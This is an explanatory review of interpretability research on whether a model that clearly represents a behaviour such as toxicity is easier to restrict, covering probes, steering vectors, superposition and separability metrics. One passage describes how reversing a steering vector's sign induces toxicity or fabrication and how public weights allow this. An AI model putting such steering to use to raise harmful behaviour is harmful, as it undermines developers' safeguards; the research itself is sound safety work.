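# Whether a model's internal representation of a behaviour affects how easily that behaviour can be controlled

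## What it means for a model to represent a behaviour

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, mostly from the web, and some of that text is abusive. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early study of the problem, concluded that toxicity in web text probably enables models to produce toxic language even when nothing in the prompt invites it. A developer who wants a civil model can remove most of the toxic text before training, or can leave it in, let the model learn to recognise toxicity, and suppress the behaviour afterwards.

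In the experiments of *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering toxic text out of the training data made a model less able to generate toxic text but also less able to identify it. Developers can also combine removal with training against a capability, as *DETER* (2026) does for medical knowledge by taking text out of ordinary training and then using that text to train against the capability.

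Researchers hold three views on whether representing a behaviour makes a model easier to restrict. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model with a clear internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it, based on experiments with one-billion-parameter models trained on varying amounts of toxic forum posts. A second view holds that a model is safer if it never learned the behaviour or knowledge in question. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to instil the knowledge, although they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. The third view is that a readable representation may have little to do with control. In *A Survey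 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information being present in a model's activations and the model using it, because presence does not guarantee use.

The first two answers conflict less than they seem to, because O'Brien and colleagues studied knowledge, while Li and colleagues studied a propensity, which is a tendency to act in a certain way. Nearly all the evidence for the three answers comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than today's frontier systems.

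### Training, activations and the residual stream

Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues a text in whatever manner the text suggests, even if that is abusive. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on prompts paired with the responses that the developer wants. Preference optimisation makes the preferred response in each of many pairs more likely, either through a separate reward model (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or directly from the pairs (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Developers can filter toxic text out of the pretraining data, or suppress toxic behaviour later, in post-training or while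 the model runs.

The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from them afresh for every input. A transformer, the standard design for language models, turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what was already there:

x(next layer) = x(this layer) + update

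Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. GPT-2 medium, an early, small model, has 24 layers and a stream of 1,024 numbers per token; Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The layers matter because toxicity depends on context. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking", which a list of bad words would flag. The vector for "idiot" starts out the same in every sentence, but the layers mix in information from earlier words, so vectors late in the sentence can encode that the insult was a joke.

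A representation of toxicity is any pattern in these activations that carries information about toxicity, whether or not the model uses it to act. Some researchers define the word more narrowly. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers on controlling models through their internals, defines representations as the encodings that a model *uses* to capture and process information about a concept. The third answer is hard even to state under that definition, which is a good reason to prefer the looser one.

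### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

The simplest pattern would be a single toxicity neuron, one number that rises when the text turns abusive. Networks rarely oblige. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review the evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. So most researchers look for a direction, a vector v in activation space along which toxicity increases. With v scaled to length one, any activation x splits into two parts:

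x = (the part at right angles to v) + αv, where α = v · x

The number α is how far x extends along the toxicity direction, and in the simplest interpretation it measures how toxic the text is. Changing α does not affect the part of x at right angles to that direction.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features (properties of the input, such as toxicity or language) as directions of this kind. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stated the hypothesis in its current form and gave a reason to expect it to hold. Most of a network's computation is linear, so a later layer can pick out a feature in one step if it is stored along a direction, but would need several steps if it were stored in a more complicated way.

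The strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, is almost certainly false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks (an older design) store a token's position in concentric shells. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) adds further cases of features that lie along curves. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, but counterexamples cannot refute it because it allows for features that are not directions.

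Lee and colleagues therefore propose in their survey that a claim of linearity should name one model, one place in the network, one feature and one dataset. They show how much the choice of feature matters with a case in which researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations. A linear classifier was 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99 per cent accurate at telling whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A faint toxicity direction may likewise mean only that the researcher's labels divide the concept differently from the way the model does.

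The evidence that models represent toxicity linearly is fairly good. The survey lists detoxification among the properties with linear evidence, in four models that include Llama 3 8B, and the effects peak in the middle layers. The theory's proofs cover only the last layer, and this mismatch remains unexplained. The survey also reports that relations that appear often in the training text, such as country and capital, tended to become linear, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, did not. If toxicity behaves the same way, including more of it in the training text should give a cleaner toxicity direction. But the finding is a correlation, and it concerns facts rather than behaviours.

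### Reading a property with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction in a model's activation space from labelled examples. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained one for toxicity on GPT-2 medium, using 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. They ran the comments through the model, averaged the last layer's residual stream over each comment, and fitted a weight vector that turns this average into a probability of toxicity. They held back a tenth of the comments, and the probe classified 94 per cent of those correctly. That accuracy is hard to interpret without the share of toxic comments, since a classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would also score well on a mostly clean dataset. The weight vector is the probe's direction, and the vocabulary tokens that match it best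 are nearly all obscenities.

The probe's accuracy shows that GPT-2's activations contain information about toxicity, but not whether GPT-2 uses that information to produce the next word. The survey by Lee and colleagues defines these two properties separately. A model has *formed* a linear representation of a feature at some layer if there is a matrix W and an offset b such that Wx + b predicts the feature from the activation x with an average error below a set tolerance. The model *uses* the representation if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the output. Probing alone can't establish use, because a probe reads activations without changing them.

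A probe may also detect a related property instead of the one it was meant to detect. Toxic text usually has negative sentiment, as Braun points out, so a probe that detects general hostility, or just swearing, could do well on toxicity labels.

### Changing behaviour with a steering vector

To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers change the activations and observe what the model writes. A steering vector is a vector that they add to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. The original method, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needs only two prompts. One expresses the wanted property, such as love, and the other expresses its opposite, such as hate. The steering vector is the difference between their activations at a chosen layer.

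A single pair of prompts will differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the property. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Toxicity was not among the seven behaviours they tested, but the method carries over easily:

1. Write multiple-choice questions in which one answer is abusive and the other civil.
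2. Make two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the abusive answer and one in the letter of the civil answer.
3. Run both copies through the model and record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of that letter.
4. Subtract the civil activation from the abusive one and average the differences over all the questions.

The two copies of a question differ in one token, so most of what they have in common cancels. In symbols, with a(q, answer) for the recorded activation and n questions:

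s = (1/n) Σ [a(q, abusive) − a(q, civil)]

The same vector comes out if one averages all the abusive activations, averages all the civil ones and subtracts, and for this reason researchers also call it a difference of means. At run time the software adds a multiple of s to the residual stream at the chosen layer, at every position after the user's prompt:

x ← x + λs

A negative multiplier λ should make the model more civil, a positive one more abusive.

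The strength of the effect varies a good deal. In Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes from developers. Adding it raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy had little effect on the same kind of test. The probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 after adding the vector and 0.56 after subtracting it. Larger multipliers damaged the quality of the text, which limits how strongly the model can be steered.

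A probe's weight vector can also be used as a steering vector, which is the simplest way to test whether a vector that detects toxicity can also control it. In the GPT-2 study, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of their probe's vector from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity. The average toxicity score from an automated rater fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.56. When they instead trained the same model with DPO, toxicity fell to 0.208 and perplexity rose to 23.34.

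In this model, the direction that detects toxicity can also be used to control it, nearly as well as further training. This is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because the last layer is only one step from the vocabulary. The tokens that best match the probe's vector are obscenities, so subtracting the vector at that layer comes close to lowering the probability of swear words directly. A toxicity rater would score the output as less toxic even if the model's representation of hostility, contempt or threat had played no part.

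### Superposition, or why directions overlap

Steering a model along a toxicity direction also changes any other feature that lies partly along that direction. A network with as many dimensions as features could avoid this by giving each feature a direction at right angles to all the others. But language models appear to represent far more features than they have dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

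An example with three features in two dimensions shows the consequences. Toxicity, medical vocabulary and sport can be drawn as three arrows from one point on a sheet of paper. If the arrows are spread evenly, 120 degrees apart, each overlaps with each of the others by 0.5 (the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign). No arrangement of three arrows on a flat sheet has a smaller worst overlap. Pushing the activation one unit against toxicity then shifts its reading on medicine and on sport by half a unit each. If medicine and sport are instead 20 degrees apart, and toxicity is at 80 degrees to the line on which each of them lies, toxicity's overlap with each drops to about 0.17. A developer can then suppress toxicity while disturbing the other two much less, but medicine and sport now overlap by 0.94, which makes it harder to change one without changing the other.

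Li and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained on filtered text, where toxicity is rare, represents toxicity in a direction that overlaps with those of more common, unrelated features, so steering strongly against toxicity also damages other abilities. Under this hypothesis, training on a larger amount of toxic text would give toxicity a direction that overlaps less with other features.

Elhage and colleagues studied very small networks on artificial data, and they call it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks. They gave one such network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that overlap in this way seldom interfere with each other if they seldom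 occur together.

A 4,096-dimensional space also has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a sheet of paper, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a network can hold exponentially many features relative to its neurons, even if it both stores and reads them linearly. Lack of space alone therefore does not force toxicity to overlap heavily with other features, but only measurement can show whether training makes it overlap anyway.

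Some features would overlap however many dimensions a model had. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related in the data. Toxicity and negative sentiment probably overlap in this structural way. Braun cites a related case in which steering a language model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Training on more toxic text might separate toxicity from medicine or sport, but it would probably do much less to separate it from anger, since toxicity and anger occur together in the text.

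## Splitting the question into claims that can be tested

Researchers often conflate two questions: whether more toxic text in the training data gives toxicity a cleaner direction, and whether a cleaner direction makes toxicity easier to restrict. This is partly because "the model represents toxicity" can mean several things, and partly because "easier to restrict" depends on the method.

### Four meanings of "represents the behaviour"

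Someone who claims that a model represents a behaviour may mean any of the following:

- Recognition: the model can tell whether a text that it reads shows the behaviour.
- Self-monitoring: the model's activations register that the text it is writing shows the behaviour.
- Propensity: the model tends to act in that way, given some range of prompts.
- Knowledge: the model holds the facts or skills that the behaviour requires, whether or not it tends to use them.

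Recognition and self-monitoring are patterns in activations, so researchers can look for them with a probe. Propensity and knowledge are properties of the weights, and researchers usually test for them from the model's output. O'Brien and colleagues separate propensity from knowledge by whether a behaviour requires precise facts. Hazardous biology consists of such facts, which come from a small part of the training text, whereas a model can be toxic without knowing anything precise.

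Toxicity shows why recognition and propensity need separate tests. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* measured both in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training on data without its least toxic documents gave the best recognition on every test set. But recognition and propensity both fell when toxic text was filtered out, and both rose when low-quality text was filtered out instead. The models of Li and colleagues come closer to separating the two. The one trained only on clean web text was the worst of the series at detecting toxicity, yet its continuations of provocative prompts still averaged 41.4 on an automated toxicity scale of 0 to 100. Apparently a model needs little skill at recognising abuse to continue it.

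A propensity also depends on the prompts. *RealToxicityPrompts* found that further training on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but some prompts could still lead them to produce it. Anyone who claims that training removed the propensity has to specify for which prompts.

Self-monitoring has the least evidence behind it. Li and colleagues hope that toxic training data will give a model "better self-awareness when it generates toxic content", but their probes read activations from 8,960 human-labelled texts from other sources, so they tested only whether the model recognises toxic text. Work on false statements comes closer to testing self-monitoring. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) note that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to detect a model's own falsehoods from its activations. Galeone and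 colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter chat model, about invented places such as "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated invented from real entities perfectly, yet the model made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time. Because the probe reads the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, it shows that the model recognises an unfamiliar name, but not whether the model registers that its answer is made up.

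The senses are easier to separate in hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues began their filtering with a list of key terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The list could roughly recognise hazardous biology without containing any knowledge of biology. The language models trained on the filtered data had the propensity to answer but lacked the knowledge. They had not been trained to refuse, and they answered questions well when the prompt supplied the relevant passage. Without the passage, they scored no better than chance on the tests that hid the alternative answers. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations produced by hazardous text, gave the reverse case. It made an unfiltered model fail the biology questions too, but fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly restored the scores, which suggests that the knowledge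 had remained in the weights.

Developers who want a civil model try to lower its propensity for toxic output, whereas those worried about pathogens try to remove knowledge. So even if toxicity is easier to control when a model recognizes it clearly, more argument is needed to show that the same holds for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it doesn't hold there at all.

### Three claims of rising strength

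Let R stand for how clearly a model represents a behaviour, C for its controllability, and D for the amount of text in the training data that shows the behaviour. The view that clear representation helps then splits into three claims:

1. Predictive: where R is higher, C tends to be higher.
2. Causal: raising R while holding everything else fixed raises C.
3. Mediated: raising D raises C, and does so by raising R rather than by some other route.

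Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why evidence for a weaker claim can't stand in for evidence for a stronger one. They sort questions about model internals with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Refusal is their worked example. With h for the activations at some layer, a probe can establish that

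p(refuse | h) ≠ p(refuse),

which means that refusal is decodable from h. An intervention that sets h to a chosen value h̃ can establish that

p(refuse | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(refuse),

which means that changing h changes refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that h is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack. The counterfactual question concerns a single case: for this prompt, on which the model complied with a harmful request, would a different h have made it refuse?

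Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, such as "encodes" and "mediates", rather than to unreliable findings.

The predictive claim can be tested by looking for an association, but the causal claim requires an intervention. The causal claim is about how clearly the model encodes the behaviour, so testing it means making the encoding clearer and then checking whether the behaviour becomes easier to restrict. Steering experiments don't do this, because they move an activation along a direction rather than making the encoding clearer. Experiments that change the encoding are harder than steering and much rarer. The mediated claim is harder still to test, because it concerns what C would have been if the training data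 had changed and the representation had not. Joshi and colleagues put claims about mediators on the counterfactual rung.

What would refute each claim?

The predictive claim fails if C does not rise with R, provided that R varies widely and the measurements are reliable. If R varies only slightly, finding no rise in C is little evidence against the claim.

The causal claim fails if sharpening the representation without changing the data makes the behaviour no easier to restrict with the same trade-offs. One possible method is a training penalty that favours features at right angles to each other. Joshi and colleagues point to work by Miller and others (2026) in which such a penalty reduced interference between features. If it gave a model a much cleaner toxicity direction, but prompting, fine-tuning and steering removed no more toxicity than before, the causal claim would be wrong for that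 model.

The mediated claim is that extra toxic text makes toxicity easier to control by sharpening the model's representation of it. This claim fails if the extra text improves control by the same amount when researchers prevent the representation from sharpening. It also fails if the representation sharpens but control does not improve. Intermediate results are likely, with only part of the effect depending on the representation, and estimating the size of that part requires an experiment designed to measure it.

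Establishing the mediated claim also establishes the causal one, at least for the changes in representation that the data produced. However, a causal effect can exist without any correlation. For example, extra toxic text might make restriction easier by sharpening the representation, but also make it harder by strengthening the propensity. If the two effects roughly cancelled, R and C would look unrelated across models. A null correlation is therefore evidence against the causal claim only if the researcher has accounted for such influences.

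### Comparing behaviours, models or layers

"Where R is higher" can refer to three different comparisons, and studies don't always keep them apart.

A researcher can compare different behaviours in one model and ask whether the clearly represented ones are easier to restrict. A researcher can also compare models that differ in how clearly they represent one behaviour, as Li and colleagues did. A third option is to compare layers in one model to find where a steering vector for a single behaviour works best.

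Suppose that every chat model represents the choice between bullet points and plain prose very clearly and switches easily between them, and that every chat model represents sycophancy faintly and prompting rarely reduces it. Clarity and control would correlate perfectly across behaviours, but this wouldn't show whether a model that represented sycophancy more clearly would be less sycophantic after training. Formatting might be easy to control because it is a simple choice that doesn't change the content, and that simplicity might also give it a clear direction. Braun leaves open which behaviours models learn to represent in a simple linear form, and calls for replication across model sizes, training stages and architectures. Until someone answers the question about linear form, the nature of the behaviour could explain any correlation across behaviours.

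Depth confounds comparisons between layers. A late layer may separate two kinds of text well because much of the processing has already happened, and it may respond well to steering because little processing remains to undo its effect.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) studied six chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with 38 datasets. They treated each pairing of a dataset with a layer as one observation, so their raw correlations mix differences between behaviours with differences between layers. When they removed the average effect of each layer, which leaves mainly differences between datasets, the rank correlation between steerability and their best measure of separability was 0.72. When they instead removed the average effect of each dataset, which leaves mainly differences between layers, it was 0.56. Both correlations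 are substantial, but neither analysis compares models that learned the same behaviour from different data, which is the comparison that matters to a developer deciding whether to filter training data.

### Training data as a common cause

The rival explanations are easier to see as a diagram. Three paths lead from the training data to controllability:

training data → representation → controllability

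training data → base rate of the behaviour → controllability

training data → response to further training or prompting → controllability

The mediated claim is about the top path. If only the other two paths exist, a model trained on more toxic text will still represent toxicity more clearly and differ in how easily its toxicity can be controlled. The two will be correlated although neither affects the other. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem within a single model, where an earlier layer might encode another concept that influences both the activations under study and the refusal.

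There is good reason to take the lower paths seriously, because one change to the data can affect several measurements at once. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, adding toxic text until it made up 10 per cent of the data raised the untreated model's average toxicity from 41.4 to 49.5 on one set of prompts and from 31.2 to 46.1 on another. Recognition and probe accuracy also rose with the toxic share.

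The base rate matters most when researchers measure control as a drop. A prompt that asked for respectful output lowered toxicity by 9.3 points in the clean model, from 41.4 to 32.1, and by 20.4 points in the model with 10 per cent toxic data, from 49.5 to 29.1. The second model's drop is more than twice as large, but its final level is 3 points lower. A model that starts higher has further to fall, so the final level is probably the fairer measure. The base rate still affects this measure, because a high starting level can make a low final level harder to reach.

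The path through response to training is less obvious, but there are some candidates. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant and added toxic text to it, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the models with more toxic data also trained on more text. They also found that a moderate amount of toxic text improved scores on a test of general knowledge, perhaps because it made the language more varied. A generally more capable model might follow an instruction to be civil more reliably, regardless of the state of its toxicity direction.

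The training data may still affect control by changing the representation. But a comparison of models trained on different data can support the claim "this data made toxicity easier to restrict" without establishing why.

### When the measure of control contains the representation

The correlation between R and C can also come from how researchers define the two quantities. Bhattarai and Alhanai's study is a convenient example because it includes their full definitions.

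They start from a difference of means, μ, which they compute for each dataset and layer. Their best measure of separability is a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (spread of the activations with the behaviour + spread of those without it),

where the spread is the total variance over all dimensions. To measure steerability, they steer with λμ for several values of λ. At each value they record the model's preference m for the answer that shows the behaviour, which is that answer's raw score minus the other answer's. Steerability is the slope of the best straight line through m against λ.

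So μ appears on both sides. For small pushes the slope is approximately

slope ≈ g · μ = ‖g‖ ‖μ‖ cos θ,

where g describes how m responds to a small change in the activation, and θ is the angle between g and μ. Double the length of μ and leave everything else alone. The slope doubles, because each unit of λ is now a push twice as large, and the SNR goes up fourfold. Two behaviours could have equally effective directions and still produce a strong correlation between SNR and steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai computed μ on one half of each dataset and steerability on the other half. This guards against overfitting, but it does nothing about the shared term.

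The length of μ can't explain all of the relation with steerability, though. They also tried a measure that ignores length, the average cosine between μ and the activation difference for each pair of answers. Across the six models, its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, compared with 0.69 to 0.82 for the SNR.

Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations around a feature direction they had chosen, then measured how close the estimated direction μ came to it. The SNR tracked that closeness with a rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that high separability mainly means the researcher has located the direction accurately, and that an accurately located direction steers better. The result is useful for choosing among steering vectors, but it is weaker than showing that clearly represented behaviours are easier to restrict, because the clarity may only be improving the researcher's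 estimate. Wehner and colleagues call the extracted vector a "concept operator" and distinguish it from the representation in the model that it is meant to capture.

Galeone and colleagues had a related problem. Their example of a behaviour where detection and control coincide is whether Gemma wraps its output in code formatting. One vector, taken from the model's output weights, both distinguishes the two formats and switches between them. But when they built a detector independently from activations, it was nearly at right angles to that vector. They acknowledge that the apparent agreement came from using a single vector in both roles.

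The remedy is to include control methods that don't require extracting a direction from the model's representation, such as prompting, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. A clear representation may still help the two training methods, since training could use what the model already encodes, but experiments would have to show this because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

Li and colleagues included such methods. After DPO, toxicity on the first set of prompts was 38.9 for the model trained on clean data and 27.5 for the model trained with 10 per cent toxic data. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 39.3 and 37.6. Together with the prompting result, these figures are better evidence than any steering result that toxic training data makes toxicity easier to restrict, although the advantage under supervised fine-tuning is small. These results avoid the circularity,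 but they do not establish that the representation made toxicity easier to restrict, because the training data is a common cause of everything the study measured. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only steering with a difference of means, and their correlation across behaviours has not yet been tested with an independent method.

### The same handle can raise the behaviour

If adding λμ raises a behaviour at a steady rate, subtracting it lowers the behaviour at the same rate, so the same vector can make a model safer or less safe. In practice the two effects can differ in size, as they did for corrigibility in the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues. But a vector that gives a developer good control over a behaviour usually also gives good control to anyone else who can change the activations.

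Galeone and colleagues showed that steering can either increase refusals or cause fabrication, using small sets of 15 invented and 15 real entities for each model. They used the same method to build a direction from each model's output weights. Pushing Qwen 2.5 1.5B along its direction raised refusals of questions about invented entities from about 40 to 93 per cent. Llama 3.2 1B already refused all such questions, so they pushed it the other way, and it then fabricated answers to 80 per cent of them while still answering the questions about real entities. Bhattarai and Alhanai similarly warn that a statistic developers can use to predict which behaviours are easy to suppress also lets attackers predict which ones are easy to induce.

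A company that serves a model from its own machines can keep the steering vector and its sign private, but once the weights are public, anyone can reverse the sign or leave the steering out. The model's behaviour without intervention then matters. Li and colleagues found that a model trained with 10 per cent toxic data did better than the clean model under prompting and DPO, but was more toxic without intervention. The more controllable of two models can therefore be the less safe one, so a study has to report how far the behaviour can rise as well as how far it can fall.

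## Measuring how a behaviour is represented and how easily it is restricted

Researchers measure the clarity of a representation (R) and the controllability of a behaviour (C) in several ways, and each measure has a weakness that can change which behaviour or model ranks higher. To compare the measures, suppose that a model's activations contain only two numbers, and that a researcher records them for many texts with behaviour A and many without it. Each group forms a round, normally distributed cloud with a variance of 1 in each dimension, and their centres are 2 units apart. For behaviour B, the centres are only 1 unit apart and the variance is 2 in each dimension, so the clouds overlap much more.

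### Probe accuracy and AUC

The simplest measure of R is the accuracy of a linear probe on held-out examples. With equal numbers of texts in the two groups, the best possible probe classifies 84 per cent of texts correctly for A and 64 per cent for B. But accuracy depends on the mix of examples, as with the GPT-2 toxicity probe.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, does not depend on the mix. A probe gives every text a score, and the researcher picks a threshold above which a text counts as showing the behaviour. The ROC curve plots the share of texts with the behaviour that land above the threshold against the share of texts without it that do, for every possible threshold. As Braun notes, the area under this curve is a probability:

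AUC = P(score of a random text with the behaviour > score of a random text without it)

Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Behaviour A has an AUC of 0.92 and B has 0.69.

Accuracy and AUC reach their maximum once the groups no longer overlap, so they cannot measure any further separation. The probe that distinguished invented places from real ones in Gemma 2 2B was perfect from the fifth layer on, so neither measure could show whether the distinction became clearer in later layers.

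Probe accuracy can also mislead when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because a linear classifier can then almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if they are labelled at random. Braun, for example, fitted probes to 250 pairs of activations from Llama 2 7B Chat, which makes 500 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Accuracy on the training examples therefore doesn't show whether the activations encode the behaviour, so the probes have to be tested on held-out examples.

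Held-out examples don't protect against surface cues, since the same cues occur in them too. If most of the toxic texts contain swear words, a probe that detects swear words will do well on new toxic texts. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they keep the texts and the probe but replace the labels with arbitrary ones that depend only on a surface feature. For toxicity, one could assign every word in the vocabulary to group 0 or group 1 by coin toss, label each text by the group of its last word, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The gap between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

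selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A probe with 94 per cent accuracy on toxicity and 90 per cent on the control task would mostly show that the activations preserve the identity of words and that the probe can memorise a list of them. If accuracy on the control task were 55 per cent, the same 94 per cent would be much better evidence of a toxicity representation. Even then, the probe might be detecting negative sentiment. The control task can't rule that out, because its labels are random, whereas sentiment is a real property of the text that correlates with toxicity. The probe would have to be tested on texts that have only one of the two properties, such as angry complaints that insult nobody.

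In multiple-choice data, the answer letter can be a simple cue. If the abusive answer were always option A, a probe trained at the answer letter could learn to detect the letter A, and a steering vector from the same data would push the model towards outputting "A". Bhattarai and Alhanai avoid this by assigning the letters at random.

### Distance between the groups

The discriminability index d' keeps rising after AUC has reached its ceiling. The researcher projects every activation onto one direction, which leaves a single number per text, and divides the gap between the group averages by the typical spread within a group. With p⁺ and p⁻ for the projections of the two groups,

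d' = |mean(p⁺) − mean(p⁻)| / √(½ (var(p⁺) + var(p⁻)))

Along the line through the two centres, A has a d' of 2/1 = 2, and B has 1/√2 = 0.71.

The value of d' depends on the direction along which it is measured. Braun mainly uses the line through the two group means, which is also the direction of the steering vector. If the groups form long, slanted clouds, they can overlap heavily along that line but separate well along another. Linear discriminant analysis finds such a direction, w ∝ Σ⁻¹(mean⁺ − mean⁻), by using the within-group covariance Σ to correct for the clouds' shape. So a low d' along the steering vector may reflect a poor vector rather than an unclear representation of the behaviour.

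Braun also risked overfitting by projecting the same activations that had produced the vector. For n examples per group of pure noise, with equal variance in all D dimensions, this procedure gives a d' of about √(2D/n). With 250 examples per group and 4,096 dimensions, d' would be about 5.7 even if the model didn't represent the behaviour at all. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the actual inflation is probably much smaller, but projecting held-out examples would avoid the problem.

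Bhattarai and Alhanai prefer the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻), where tr Σ⁺ and tr Σ⁻ are the traces of the two covariance matrices. It can be computed without choosing a direction. The SNR is 4/(2 + 2) = 1 for A and 1/(4 + 4) = 0.125 for B. A's SNR is 8 times B's, while its d' is only 2.8 times B's, because the SNR squares the distance.

The drawback is that the SNR counts variance in every dimension, including those unrelated to the behaviour. If the activations for A had 98 more dimensions, each with a variance of 1 and no difference between the two groups, the SNR would fall from 1 to 4/200 = 0.02, while d' along the line between the centres would stay at 2. Comparing the SNR between models of different widths is therefore risky. A dataset with varied questions may also score lower than one with uniform questions, because the variety of topics adds to the spread,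 even though it cancels when one subtracts the activations for the two answers to the same question.

Mean alignment uses those subtractions directly. If Δᵢ is the difference between the two activations of pair i, and μ is the average of all the differences,

mean alignment = (1/n) Σ (μ · Δᵢ) / (‖μ‖ ‖Δᵢ‖)

Mean alignment is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. It equals 1 if every pair differs in the same direction. Braun points out that it depends on how the activations are paired, whereas μ does not. Mean alignment ignores length, so a behaviour that shifts activations slightly but in a consistent direction can score as well as one that shifts them a long way. It is also too high for small datasets, because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. Random differences in a high-dimensional space score about 1/√n, which is 0.06 for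 250 pairs but 0.32 for ten.

Braun tested how many pairs are needed to produce a stable vector, using 36 datasets of model behaviours. For most of them, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and a vector from 150 pairs had one above 0.95. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs. All of these separability measures tend to rise with steerability across behaviours, but that doesn't show which of them best measures how clearly a behaviour is represented.

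### Overlap with other features

Entanglement measures something that separability leaves out. The groups with and without a behaviour can be far apart along a direction that also carries several other features. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature,

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where all the feature directions v have length one. They take the absolute value because two opposite directions are as hard to separate as two identical ones, since pushing along one always moves the reading on the other.

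The cosine between two directions gives the size of this side effect. Moving an activation 2 units along behaviour A's direction also moves it along a neighbouring direction, by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 units if the cosine is 0.8 and by 2 × 0.43 = 0.86 units if it is 0.43. A developer can avoid this by pushing at right angles to the neighbouring direction, but then needs a longer push to move the activation the same 2 units along A's direction. The push must be 2/√(1 − 0.8²) = 3.3 units long if the cosine is 0.8 and 2.2 units long if it is 0.43. This method only prevents movement along neighbouring directions that the developer knows about.

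How low can entanglement go? If a model stores N features in M dimensions and N is greater than M, the Welch bound gives a floor for the largest overlap:

largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1) M))

The squared overlaps between all ordered pairs of directions, counting each direction with itself, add up to at least N²/M, with equality when the directions spread evenly over the space. The N overlaps of a direction with itself are each 1, so the other N(N − 1) squared overlaps add up to at least N²/M − N. Dividing this bound by N(N − 1) gives a lower bound on their average, and the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average.

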